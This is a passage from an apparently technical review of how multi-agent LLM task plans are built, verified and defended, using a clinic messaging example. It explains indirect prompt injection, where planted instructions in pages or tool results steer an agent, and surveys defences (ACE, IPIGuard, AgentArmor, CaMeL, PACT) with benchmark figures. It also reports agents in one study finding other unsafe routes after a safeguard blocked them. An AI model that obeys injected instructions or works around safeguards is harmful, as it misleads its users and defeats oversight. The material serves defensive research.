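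SquidAgent's workers start with a copy of the planner's whole conversation, whereas Task-Decoupled Planning gives its workers as little context as possible. Removing the shared conversation cut SquidAgent's output per second by 28%. This is compatible with Task-Decoupled Planning's results because the tasks differ. The chapters of a textbook need the same notation, but an agent looking for a hotel doesn't need the record of a flight search. With patient data, privacy is another reason to share less.

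Adding more agents to a team eventually increases the number of tokens each one uses. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams of agents that build web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and rose after that. Eight agents may still use more tokens in total than two.

### Agent teams in Claude Code

Claude Code has an agent-team mode in which a lead session starts and coordinates other sessions, which can also message each other directly. *When Parallelism Pays Off* compares this mode with a single agent, a team with one agent per file, and its own system, Co-Coder, on 28 Python projects. Co-Coder builds a graph of which files use which, keeps closely connected files with the same agent, and schedules the rest by their dependencies.

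The 18 larger projects gave these averages over three runs each:

| Method | Tests passed | Seconds | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20.1% | 2,756 | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 23.3% | 1,771 | $1.65 |
| Claude Code agent teams | 16.3% | 680 | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 34.1% | 1,315 | $0.67 |

*When Parallelism Pays Off* takes Claude Code's low score as evidence that working in parallel without a good division of the work harms quality. But Claude Code's results varied widely between runs on one project with 204 tests, where it passed an average of 67.3 with a standard deviation of 95.2. Three runs would give those numbers if two passed nothing and the third passed about 202. Poor coordination might cause such complete failures, but so might a technical fault. All four methods also used OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini, which Claude Code had to reach through a proxy, so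 the result is weak evidence of how agent teams perform with the Anthropic models they were built for.

The comparison between Co-Coder and one agent per file is more informative, because both used the same software and the same description of the files and differed mainly in how they divided and scheduled the work. Using one agent per file cost 60% more than using a single agent, for a gain of 3.2 percentage points, partly because agents wrote files that did not fit together and then had to redo them.

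### How errors add up

Suppose each of the clinic's seven subtasks has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all seven are right is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Now add a check that catches 80% of errors and allows one retry for each error it catches. A subtask then ends up right with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

and all seven are right with probability 0.988⁷, or about 92%. Length matters as much as accuracy. In the version of the plan with 803 subtasks, even 99.9% accuracy on each would give a fully correct run only 45% of the time.

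The 92% includes a retry for F, but the clinic can't really retry F because it cannot take back sent messages. Without that retry, the figure falls to about 88%. The clinic would do better to check the recipients and texts just before F starts.

A retry may also repeat the original mistake, since a model that misunderstood an instruction will often misunderstand it again. If only half of the retries succeed, each subtask is right 97% of the time and the whole plan about 81% of the time.

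Errors in different subtasks are rarely independent, which can help or hurt. If they always occurred together, 95% of runs would be perfect and the other 5% would have all seven subtasks wrong, so more runs would succeed but the bad ones would be much worse. Dependence between the worker and the checker is only harmful. If both are the same model and misread "overdue" in the same way, the check will miss far more than 20% of errors.

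The calculation also assumes that the job is correct if all seven subtasks are correct. In the faulty clinic plan, patients who opted out will still receive messages even if every subtask does exactly what its description requires. Correct results can also be incompatible, as when C and E identify patients differently.

Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These numbers are estimates, based on the tokens in each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. On average, independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%. The measure behind the 17.2 figure also did not help predict performance once the analysis accounted for efficiency and the other measures of coordination. A lead agent that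 reviews results before combining them may well catch mistakes, but this study does not show that it prevents three-quarters of them.

### Repairing a plan during the run

When a subtask fails, the system can repair that subtask alone, redo everything that used its result, or rebuild the graph. To do any of these without starting over, it needs a record of which subtasks have finished and what each produced.

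Repairing one subtask takes the least work if no other subtask has used the bad result. If the guidance page fails to load and B needs a second attempt, B finishes at minute 4. The clinic loses no time, because E had to wait for A until then anyway. A second attempt at E, however, delays the whole job by six minutes. In Task-Decoupled Planning, a supervising model labels the subtask after every action as complete, failed or needing more steps, and can order a new plan for that subtask alone. If the model marks a failed subtask as complete, the subtasks that depend on it will use the bad result.

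In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent finds no return flight from Peoria to Colorado Springs on the planned date. The system looks for other transport within the same subtask and leaves the hotel search unchanged. This works if the traveller still leaves on the same day. If the alternative leaves a day later, the traveller needs another night in a hotel, and a repair confined to the transport subtask would not add it.

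If other subtasks have already used a bad result, the executor has to follow the arrows forward and redo everything they reach. Suppose someone notices at minute 10, just before F starts, that C used an old copy of the contact details. C and D have to run again, but the drafts from E can be kept. Sending starts at minute 15 and the job ends at minute 17. If the mistake were in A, only B's result could be kept.

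After F has run, the repair needs a new subtask, such as sending a correction. A missing arrow also makes this kind of repair incomplete. The faulty plan has no path from D to F, so an executor that corrected D would rerun the report but leave the messages unchanged.

Co-Coder uses a coarser version of this method. When a test fails, it finds the group of files responsible and sends the repair to the agent that owns them. It then reruns the tests, for a fixed number of rounds. This limits how much each agent has to read, but a failure caused by a mismatch between two groups' files may have no single owner.

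The planner has to rebuild the graph when the remaining subtasks no longer lead to the goal. For instance, if the contact database were offline, the planner might replace C with a search of the appointment system. Task-Decoupled Planning checks for such changes after each batch of subtasks, and can add or remove subtasks or rewrite the descriptions of unfinished ones. A change can bring in tools and data that were not in the original plan, so an earlier approval may no longer cover it.

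Some jobs need a new graph even when nothing fails. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. LLMCompiler proposes several first moves in parallel and keeps the most promising. It can plan the next round only after this selection, because the next moves build on the ones it kept. With GPT-4, it solved 75% of 100 games, about the same as the step-by-step version of the method, and took 84 seconds per game instead of 241.

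## Checks on the graph before anything runs

The clinic can easily correct a wrong arrow while the plan is still text. A program can find such an error before the plan runs if it has each subtask's name, its dependencies, the tool it uses and what that tool changes, along with a rule to test the plan against. The clinic's JSON plan supplies names and dependencies. The version with placeholders also shows the tools, because each line is a tool call. Neither contains a rule about patients who opted out, so a program cannot determine which plan is correct and which is faulty.

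*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, distinguishes checks before, during and after execution. A static check could find the wrong arrow into F before the run starts. A runtime check could compare F's recipients with the opt-out register at minute 10 and block the sending. The comparison in the report, G, comes after the messages have gone out. The static check covers every order in which the plan could run, but it examines only the plan. If D runs on time and returns the wrong list, only a check on the list itself will reveal the error.

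Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules. In one study of household agents, it cut unsafe actions by 65%. In a study of agents that carry out transactions, a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes and, in most settings, still finished fewer than one task in twenty without an error or a safety violation. This is some reason to examine the whole plan before it runs, but the evidence is weak. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade for certainty, and each of those rests on only one or two studies.

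### Tests that need no knowledge of the job

The tests for loops, repeated identifiers and missing subtasks apply to any plan, as does a test for dead ends. A dead end in a task DAG is a non-final subtask whose result no other subtask uses. It suggests wasted work or a missing arrow.

The faulty clinic plan passes all of these tests only because the report, G, needs D's list. D has lost its arrow to F but still has one to G. If the clinic had wanted a report on the sent messages alone, G would not need the list, and D would be a dead end.

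A type test compares what each subtask produces with what the next one accepts. It would stop a planner from giving F the guidance page as its list of recipients, but not from giving it C's list, because C and D both produce lists of contacts. The clinic could change this by giving C's output the type `contacts` and D's output the type `cleared_contacts`, and by making the sending tool accept only `cleared_contacts`. The wrong arrow would then be a type error in every plan that used the tool, as long as only D's tool can label a list as cleared.

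### Agentproof

Most rules about required steps need more than a type test. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks such rules on branching workflows built in four frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. General-purpose model checkers, which test a system's possible behaviour against a rule, could do the same job, but someone would first have to describe the workflow in the checker's own language, which takes about 60 lines for an email workflow with eight nodes. Agentproof instead extracts the graph from the framework's own objects.

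The extracted graph is a tuple

G = (V, E, κ_V, κ_E, T, v₀, V_f)

V is the set of nodes and E the set of arrows. κ_V gives each node one of eight kinds: entry, exit, tool, language model, router, human, subgraph or pass-through. κ_E marks each arrow as direct, conditional, parallel or loop. T lists the tools each node can call, v₀ is the entry and V_f is the set of exits. Agentproof then makes six structural checks:

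1. A route leads from the entry to every exit.
2. Every node that the entry leads to has a route to some exit.
3. Every node except an exit has an outgoing arrow.
4. Every arrow out of a router is conditional.
5. The graph contains at least one human node.
6. Every tool node names its tools.

When a check fails, Agentproof prints a witness path, a specific route through the graph that shows the fault. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails and forgets to connect it to the sending step. The witness path runs from the start through the classifier, the router and the normal-priority handler to the new drafting step, where it stops. Tests that used only urgent emails would never take that route.

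The check for a human node is weak because a workflow passes if a person appears anywhere in it, even a manager who signs off the report after the messages have gone out. An optional version in Agentproof looks for routes around the approval gates. The developer names the sensitive tools, and the program deletes every human node and searches outwards from the entry. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, the route it took avoids every gate. Suppose the clinic used a branching workflow that sent lists of more than 50 patients to a manager and shorter lists straight to the sending tool. The search would still reach the sending tool through the branch for shorter lists, and the program would report that route.

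Agentproof compiles each rule about order into a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The rule "remove opted-out patients before sending" needs three states: "not yet removed", "removed", and "violated". The removal step moves the machine from "not yet removed" to "removed". If a sending step comes while the machine is in "not yet removed", the machine moves to "violated" and stays there. The program searches over pairs of a node and a state. If it can reach any node with the machine in "violated", the steps that led there are the witness path.

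The search visits each pair of node and rule state at most once, so it does not have to list every run. The workflow with ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible runs, but its graph has only 32 nodes, including the entry and exit, if each branch contains one step. A rule with three states then gives at most 96 pairs.

Agentproof's rule language has seven forms and no operators that refer to the past. To write the clinic's rule, a developer would have to tag every step except sending and require that tag on each step until the removal step occurs. The form for "b must follow a" also misses some violations because, by the published definition, the machine reaches "violated" only if a happens a second time before b. A workflow that drafts an email once and finishes without the required review would therefore not break the rule.

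Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had an exit that no route could reach, one had a router with unconditional arrows, and one had a tool node with no tools listed. Ten lacked a required human gate. Xavier and colleagues stress that these counts don't show how common such faults are, because they designed the set to include known mistakes.

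Xavier and colleagues report one clear false alarm among the ten workflows this check flagged and a precision of 0.75, which implies three clear violations. The other six were arguable, since a low-risk workflow may not need a person. The eight workflows that passed had a human node somewhere, but it did not necessarily guard the sensitive step.

Xavier and colleagues' comparison with testing is more useful. They wrote 15 rules and generated ten random runs of each workflow. For the two main kinds of rule, the static search found every violation that appeared in the runs. It also found one that the runs had missed, where no review followed an email draft. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes.

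The search can also raise false alarms, because it treats every branch as possible. If two routers test the same condition, no real run can take the "yes" branch at one and the "no" branch at the other, but the search will still follow that route. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

### Restating the rules for a task DAG

Agentproof treats a run as a single route through the graph, so in a branching workflow, the rule "every path to F must pass through D" ensures that the opt-out check (D) comes before sending (F) in every run. In a task DAG, F waits for every task with an arrow pointing to it, so one path from D to F guarantees the same order.

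The workflow rule gives the wrong answer when applied unchanged to the correct clinic plan. A program that deletes D and searches for a path to F finds A-E-F and rejects the plan. But A-E-F only carries the texts to F, and the texts don't need to pass through the opt-out check.

The order rule for a task DAG requires D, the opt-out check, to be an ancestor of F, the task that sends the messages. The correct plan passes and the faulty plan fails. The evidence of failure is an order of work, such as A, B, E, C, F, D, G, rather than a path. The faulty plan allows 14 orders, and in five of them the clinic sends the messages before it checks for opt-outs. In the other nine, it checks first but ignores the result.

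To cover the data as well, the clinic needs a rule that every path from C to F must pass through D. To check this, the program deletes D and searches forwards from C. In the correct plan, C's only arrow goes to D, so the search ends immediately without reaching F. In the faulty plan, the search reaches F in one step, and the witness path is C-F. The rule also catches the incomplete repair in which F waits for D but still reads C's list, provided the plan records where F gets its list.

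| Test | Correct plan | Faulty plan | F waits for D but reads from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, missing subtasks or dead ends | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Every path to F passes through D | Fail (A-E-F) | Fail (A-E-F) | Fail (A-E-F) |
| D is an ancestor of F | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Every path from C to F passes through D | Pass | Fail (C-F) | Fail (C-F) |

The ancestor rule is still needed alongside the rule about paths from C. If the planner left out both C-F and D-F, F would depend only on E. No path would lead from C to F, so the plan would pass the path rule, and F could run before anyone had checked for opt-outs. The path search also has to start at the task that introduces the contact details, which here is C. If A's export already contained telephone numbers, the search would have to start from A, and A-E-F would be flagged again whether or not the drafts contained any numbers. A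 program needs labels on the data to tell whether they do.

Rules about approval gates need the same change. Suppose a manager, H, must approve D's list before F can start. Deleting H still leaves the path A-E-F, so Agentproof's search would report a route around the gate, even though F cannot start without H's approval. To confirm that F requires this approval, the check should test whether H is an ancestor of F.

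The stricter rule, that every path to F must pass through H, is still useful for a different purpose, which is checking that everything F uses has gone to the manager first. If H receives both the list and the texts and passes them to F, the rule holds. If H approves only the list, the rule fails, and the witness A-E-F correctly shows that nobody approved the texts.

An automaton can also check a task DAG, but the search must then track the set of finished subtasks instead of a single current node. The correct clinic plan has 13 possible sets, while a plan with twenty subtasks and no arrows between them has more than a million. The ancestor test avoids this growth for rules about which subtask comes before another.

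### Checking every order at once

Many rules concern the state of the world as well as the order of subtasks. In the version of the clinic plan where D deletes opted-out patients from the contact database and F reads its recipients from there, F is safe only if those patients are still absent when it starts. An update from the appointment system could put them back after D finishes and before F starts.

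Planning researchers describe each action by its preconditions, the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false. A plan that does not fully fix the order of its actions is valid if every order it allows meets every precondition and reaches the goal. The number of orders can grow exponentially with the number of actions, so testing them one at a time soon becomes impractical.

Nebel and Bäckström (1994), in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation*, proved that a program can avoid this work if every action has fixed effects. For each precondition p of each action e, it checks three things:

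1. p is true at the start, or an action that must come before e makes it true.
2. No action that could come either before or after e makes p false.
3. If an action that must come before e makes p false, another action between it and e makes p true again.

If every action's preconditions pass, the plan works in every order the graph allows. Adding a final action whose precondition is the goal includes the goal in the check. The check takes polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the plan's size.

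In the clinic example, p is "the database contains no opted-out patients". The correct plan meets condition 1, because D comes before F and makes p true. The faulty plan fails it. Suppose the correct plan also has a subtask R that updates the database from the appointment system and restores the deleted patients. If R has no fixed order relative to F, condition 2 fails. If R comes after D and before F, condition 3 fails. If R comes before D, the plan is valid.

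The method tests each action on the assumption that the others work. Nebel and Bäckström proved that this assumption is safe when every action passes. Deciding whether one fact must hold at one point can be harder than validating the whole plan. If actions elsewhere in the plan may fail, all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Validation avoids this difficulty because it rejects any plan in which an action could fail.

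Validating a plan is also no longer easy when an action's effects depend on circumstances. Suppose D removes opted-out patients if the register is online and otherwise returns the full list. Validating plans with such actions is co-NP-complete in general. One bad order is enough to prove a plan invalid, but no known method can always rule out bad orders quickly. Nebel and Bäckström suggest stricter tests that run quickly and never accept an invalid plan, but reject some valid ones. For safety review, rejecting a valid plan is usually a better error than accepting an invalid one.

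Even with fixed effects, deciding whether at least one order works is NP-complete. Such an order may be hard to find, though a proposed one is easy to check. The clinic can avoid this question because its executor may choose any allowed order, so all of them have to be safe.

### Checking a plan against approved methods

An organisation may also want to know whether a plan follows its procedures. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning starts from a library of approved ways to split large tasks into smaller ones. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) gives the example of a journey in which the traveller has to leave the house before covering the distance, and can leave by the stairs or the lift.

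The clinic's library could define "prepare the recipient list" as looking up contacts and then removing patients who opted out, and could require this task to finish before sending. That library could not produce a plan without D, or the faulty plan, which does not put D before F. However, a log showing the order A, B, C, D, E, F, G would match the library even if it came from the faulty plan, because the library fixes the steps and their order but not which list F reads.

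Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that deciding whether a plan could have come from a given library of methods for splitting tasks is NP-complete. The problem is still NP-complete when the checker is given an order in which every action can run, when no action has preconditions or effects, and when the library splits tasks only two levels deep. The difficulty lies in working out which splits produced the plan. If every method puts its subtasks in a strict sequence, a program can check a sequence of actions in polynomial time, as it would check a sentence against a grammar. However, such methods don't allow subtasks to run in parallel.

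The check can still be hard even with a record of the splits. Behnke and colleagues proved that comparing a plan with the result of known splits is also NP-complete, because subtasks with the same name can match in many ways. In the clinic plan with 803 subtasks, the program would have to match each of 200 sending subtasks in the record to one in the plan. If the planner keeps the same identifiers throughout, the matching is already known, and a program can replay the splits one at a time. *Atomic Task Graph* already keeps much of the record needed for this, because it saves every intermediate version of its graph.

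These results describe the worst case, and a plan with seven subtasks is easy to check by any method. The definition of success is a more practical concern, because Behnke and colleagues count a plan as executable if at least one order works. A clinic that adopted this definition could approve a plan with one safe order and many unsafe ones.

### Plan validators

A plan validator simulates a sequence of actions. It starts from a description of the initial state, confirms that the next action's preconditions hold, applies its effects, and repeats until the last action, when it tests whether the goal is true. VAL, a widely used validator, reads plans for problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. The clinic's sending action might look like this:

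```
(:action send_messages
  :parameters (?list ?texts)
  :precondition (and (cleared ?list) (ready ?texts))
  :effect (sent ?texts ?list))
```

If only D's action makes a list `cleared`, the faulty plan fails at F in every order, because F receives C's list. If the precondition were instead a general fact such as `(opt-out-check-done)`, the faulty plan would pass in nine of its 14 orders, because the check would have happened even though F would still be using the wrong list.

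*SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses VAL to check a language model's plan while the model is still working it out. The method applies to reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they answer. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the program pauses it and prompts it to state the plan implied by its reasoning so far. VAL labels this plan unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid, and identifies the first step that fails. The program stops the model if the plan is valid and lets it continue if the plan is safe but incomplete. If the plan is unsafe, the program gives the model VAL's explanation and, if the same error persists for three checks in a row, prompts it to try a new approach.

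Xu and colleagues tested this on 500 standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, with three versions of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the final plan was valid.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no validator | 10.4 | 54.8 | 82.8 |
| Validate the finished plan, up to three rounds | 13.6 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
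| SafeInferCom | 14.2 | 78.2 | 93.2 |
| SafeInferCom, up to three rounds | 19.6 | 90.8 | 98.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from having a validator at all. Checking only finished plans did better than a single round of SafeInferCom with the 14-billion-parameter model and almost as well with the other two model sizes. Checking during the reasoning does help when a model reaches a valid plan and then changes it. On a set of lift-scheduling problems, the largest model failed 32 times out of 100, and 27 of those failures happened this way.

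Fast Downward, a conventional planner that uses no language model, solved all 500 problems. A language model may therefore be unnecessary for planning a job that has a complete formal description. Xu and colleagues see their method as more useful where there is a validator but no ready-made planner, as in the household simulator VirtualHome. There, SafeInferCom raised the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20% to 59%, or to 69% with up to three rounds.

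In the 500 problems, "unsafe" mostly means that an action's preconditions are not met, as when a robot tries to lift a block that has another on top of it, but a plan that meets every precondition can still do harm.

### What a passed check guarantees

Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee applies only relative to the supplied task description. It does not cover conditions that the description omits, mistakes in translating the real situation into symbols, or failures when a robot carries out the plan. Agentproof's proofs are similarly limited to the extracted graph. They no longer apply if the graph changes during the run, and they do not cover what a language model writes inside a node.

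The labels on the graph can be wrong. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof identifies human nodes by looking for "human" in their names. It would miss a gate called "manager approval" and could count an automatic step called "humanize reply" as a human node. Xavier and colleagues plan to use the framework's own markers for interruptions, and note that having developers label human nodes explicitly would be more reliable still. Tool labels matter just as much, because a test that D comes before F gives the same result whether D reads today's opt-out register or last year's.

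Rules can also be wrong. One of Agentproof's sample rules, for approving new software, requires approval to come after deployment, so a workflow that installs the software and then requests permission satisfies it.

Writing rules and action descriptions by hand takes expertise, so developers may want a language model to translate them from ordinary language. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning. A wrong translation can still be valid PDDL, so the validator will apply it without an error message. If the translation of the clinic's sending action required `(found ?list)` instead of `(cleared ?list)`, VAL would accept the faulty plan in all 14 orders.

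## Tracing data from one subtask to the next

The rule that every path from C to F must pass through D works only if someone knows that the contact details enter the clinic plan at C. A program can work this out if every piece of data has a label, such as private or untrusted, and every subtask copies the labels from its inputs to its output.

Labels also help with indirect prompt injection, a danger that the order of subtasks does not reveal. In this attack, someone puts instructions into a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads it acts on them. This can happen because language models do not reliably separate the text they are processing from the instructions they should follow. In the clinic plan, B reads a page the clinic does not control, and the agent that reads it may also have access to patient records and the sending tool.

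### How labels spread through the clinic plan

Suppose the clinic uses two labels, private and untrusted. An output gets every label that any of its inputs has. A tool can also add a label. The export tool in A adds the private label because it reads patient records.

| Subtask | Takes data from | Private | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Export the list of overdue patients | Patient records | Yes | No |
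| B. Fetch a public guidance page | The web | No | Yes |
| C. Look up contact details | A | Yes | No |
| D. Remove patients who opted out | C | Yes | No |
| E. Draft the messages | A, B | Yes | Yes |
| F. Send the messages | D, E | Yes | Yes |
| G. Write a report | D, F | Yes | Yes |

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, a security design for agents that use third-party apps, state the rule for any number of labels. They arrange the labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a "join", the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. If ⊔ stands for the join, then

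label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ …

For instance, a document that combines financial and medical records gets the label {financial, medical}, and only a destination cleared for both may receive it.

The faulty plan has the same labels as the correct one, because the lists from C and D are both private and trusted. To tell the plans apart, the clinic needs a third label, "opt-outs not checked", which C adds and D removes. Removing a label breaks the inheritance rule, so only D's tool should be able to do it, as with the `cleared_contacts` type.

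Labels must also carry over when data only influences which value a program writes. In one of Li, Mallick and colleagues' examples, a program checks the first character of a secret and writes a 0 or a 1 elsewhere depending on the result. It copies nothing, but the new value reveals something about the secret. ACE therefore treats the condition of a branch as an input to everything inside the branch. In another example, a loop sends the contents of a variable and then loads bank details into it. The first round sends nothing sensitive, but the second sends the bank details. ACE detects this by recalculating the labels until they stop changing.

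### Rules for the sending step

F sends data outside the clinic, so the clinic needs a rule about what F may accept. The table compares four rules in an ordinary run and in a run where the guidance page supplied one of the recipients.

| Rule | Ordinary run | Recipient comes from the page |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing private may leave the clinic | Blocked | Blocked |
| Nothing untrusted may go into an outgoing message | Blocked | Blocked |
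| A manager must approve anything both private and untrusted | Manager decides | Manager decides |
| Recipients must be trusted, but texts may be untrusted | Allowed | Blocked |

The first two rules forbid the job, because reminders tell patients about their own care and the drafts draw on the guidance page. The third rule allows the job but sends every run to the manager, and the labels do not show which recipient or sentence to check. The fourth rule distinguishes the two cases, but it requires the checker to label F's two inputs separately instead of giving the whole call one label.

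None of the four would both allow reminders and stop the clinic from sending one patient's details to another. That requires giving each value a list of the people who may read it. A text based on two patients' records can go only to someone who may read both. If E returns all the drafts as a single output, no patient may read it, and the rule blocks every message. Drafting each message in a separate subtask solves this, but it brings the plan closer to the one with 803 subtasks, which is hard to review.

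### ACE: planning from the request alone

ACE protects against apps that return harmful instructions or have misleading descriptions. It works in three phases.

In the first, a language model receives only the user's request. It makes up "abstract apps", each with a name, a description and typed inputs and outputs, and writes a short program that calls them. The program uses a restricted form of Python that allows branches and simple loops. For the clinic, the program might call a contact finder and an opt-out filter, even though the model has no list of the clinic's installed apps.

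The second phase finds an installed app for each abstract one. A program discards installed apps whose descriptions are dissimilar to the abstract app's, and a second model judges each remaining pair separately, so one app's description cannot affect the judgment of another. If several combinations of apps would work, ACE prefers the one that needs the fewest privileges, such as access to files or the network. It then rejects the plan if the join of any app's input labels exceeds that app's clearance. ACE labels each app's output with the app's full clearance, since the app may have used anything it was allowed to see.

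In the third phase, each app runs in its own container with only the access it needs. ACE treats the results as plain data and never puts them into a prompt for its own models.

ACE would reject both the correct and the faulty plan if the clinic's messaging app had no clearance for medical data, and accept both if it did. The check also depends on users labelling their requests and data sources correctly, because ACE cannot detect a leak of data that nobody marked as sensitive.

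Li, Mallick and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 cases in which an app returns text meant to make the agent use another app. ACE never ran the attacker's app. This result supports the fixed plan more than the label check, because the test measures only which apps ran. ACE chose the right app and ran it without error in 75.2% of cases with its best pair of models, and in 47.2% with GPT-4o for both planning jobs. Li, Mallick and colleagues give no figure for the same models without ACE, so the loss of useful work is unknown. They also do not report time or token use.

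Some of the failures happen because the planner doesn't see the installed apps. When a user asked the agent to "find my future flight", the planner made up an app that searches for flights by origin, destination and date. The installed app searched existing reservations, which is probably what the user meant, but the second model rejected the match.

### IPIGuard: a fixed graph with gaps to fill

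In *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a DAG of tool calls before the agent reads any outside content. This planner works from the user's request and the tool descriptions, which the paper assumes are reliable. It marks arguments it cannot know yet as unknown and gives their types. In the clinic plan, F's recipients and texts would both start as unknown.

The executor then goes through the graph in a valid order. Before each call, a model fills in the unknown arguments from the results of earlier calls. The agent may add calls only to tools that read information without changing anything. For example, if the guidance page links to a newer version, the agent can fetch that version, but it cannot add a second sending step.

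A read from an outside service can leak private data, because the service receives the request and any data in it. IPIGuard has no data labels, so it cannot check whether a new request includes private data.

The fixed graph also doesn't block an injected instruction that calls for a tool already in the plan. F depends on E, and E's drafts may contain text from the guidance page, so that text could influence the model as it fills in F's recipients. To reduce this risk, IPIGuard asks the model to list any instructions it finds as new calls. IPIGuard doesn't run these calls but tells the model they are complete, so that the model goes back to filling in the original arguments.

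An and colleagues tested IPIGuard on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software. Pairing the tasks with attacks gives 629 test cases. With GPT-4o-mini and four kinds of attack, IPIGuard cut the average attack success rate from 13.2% to 0.7%. When there were no attacks, the undefended agent completed 66 of the 97 tasks. With IPIGuard it completed 65 in the main results and 67 in another table, so any loss of useful work was too small to measure. IPIGuard raised the average time per task from 7.1 to 13.9 seconds and more than doubled token use.

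The most damaging of the four attacks succeeded in 27.2% of cases without a defence and in 3.2% with the fixed graph alone, but the fixed graph also reduced the number of tasks completed in attack-free runs to 51. Allowing extra reads raised this number to 63, and the false completions brought the attack's success rate below 1%.

### AgentArmor: a graph rebuilt from the run

AgentArmor does not need a plan. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArmor*, start from the record of a run, which contains the prompts, the agent's stated reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Before each new call, the system does the following:

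1. It adds the proposed tool and each of its arguments to a graph of the run.
2. A language model infers which earlier prompts or results led to the choice of tool and which supplied each argument.
3. A register of tools adds effects that the record does not show, such as files a tool reads or writes.
4. The system gives known data a low, medium or high level for confidentiality and for integrity, and passes these levels along the arrows. Where inputs meet, it keeps the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity.
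5. It stops the agent if private data would reach a less private destination, or if untrusted data would reach an input that must be trusted.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to send a reminder to several people. The agent chooses the email tool based on the user's request and gets the addresses from a lookup. Since each argument has its own node, the clinic could require trusted recipients but accept untrusted text. The register also covers subtasks that communicate through a database. However, the graph grows as the agent works, so nobody can inspect it before the job starts.

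On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced successful attacks from 41% to 3%, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 73% to 72%. Task completion falls further under attack, because AgentArmor ends the whole job when it detects one. Across nine kinds of attack with GPT-4o, it completed 48% of tasks, compared with 72% without attacks. Each task took 20.9 seconds and about 19,000 extra tokens, most of them for building the graph.

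The main figures for the three designs come from different tests and models, so they cannot rank the designs.

| | ACE | IPIGuard | AgentArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the graph | Request | Request and tool descriptions | Record of the run |
| Test set | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDojo |
| Successful attacks without the defence | Not given | 13.2% | 41% |
| Successful attacks with it | 0% | 0.7% | 3% |
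| Tasks completed without the defence | Not given | 68% | 73% |
| Tasks completed with it | 75% (during attacks) | 67% | 72% |
| Seconds per task with it | Not given | 13.9 | 20.9 |

### CaMeL and labels on single arguments

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines a fixed plan with labels that the system checks during the run. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes adding static verification to CaMeL, describes the original design. One language model turns the trusted request into a program in restricted Python. A second, quarantined model extracts values from untrusted content but cannot instruct the first. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

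The clinic could use the tags to require that F's recipients come from its own database and that each recipient is allowed to read the text. Someone has to write such policies for each set of tools. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against injected instructions, left CaMeL out of one test because the policies would have been too extensive. CaMeL's programs are also hard to check before they run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes this to features of Python such as variables whose type can change and errors that change which code runs next.

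In Wang and colleagues' comparison on AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 48% of tasks, against 73% with no defence, and took 46.7 seconds per task. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that defences such as CaMeL complete fewer tasks because they judge each tool call as a whole. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager, the page should determine the text of the email but not the recipient. A rule for the whole call must either block the email or let the page influence both the text and the recipient.

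Their system, PACT, gives every argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and sets a minimum level of trust for each role. Each value carries its sources O, its trust level τ and a set B of checks it still has to pass. When two values are combined, the result is

⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

The new value keeps all the sources and all the outstanding checks, and takes the lower level of trust. In the clinic example, the opt-out label could be one of these checks, and PACT would then block F if F read C's list. The clinic would also have to declare its contact database a trusted source, because PACT expects recipients to come from the user's request, and the clinic's request doesn't name any.

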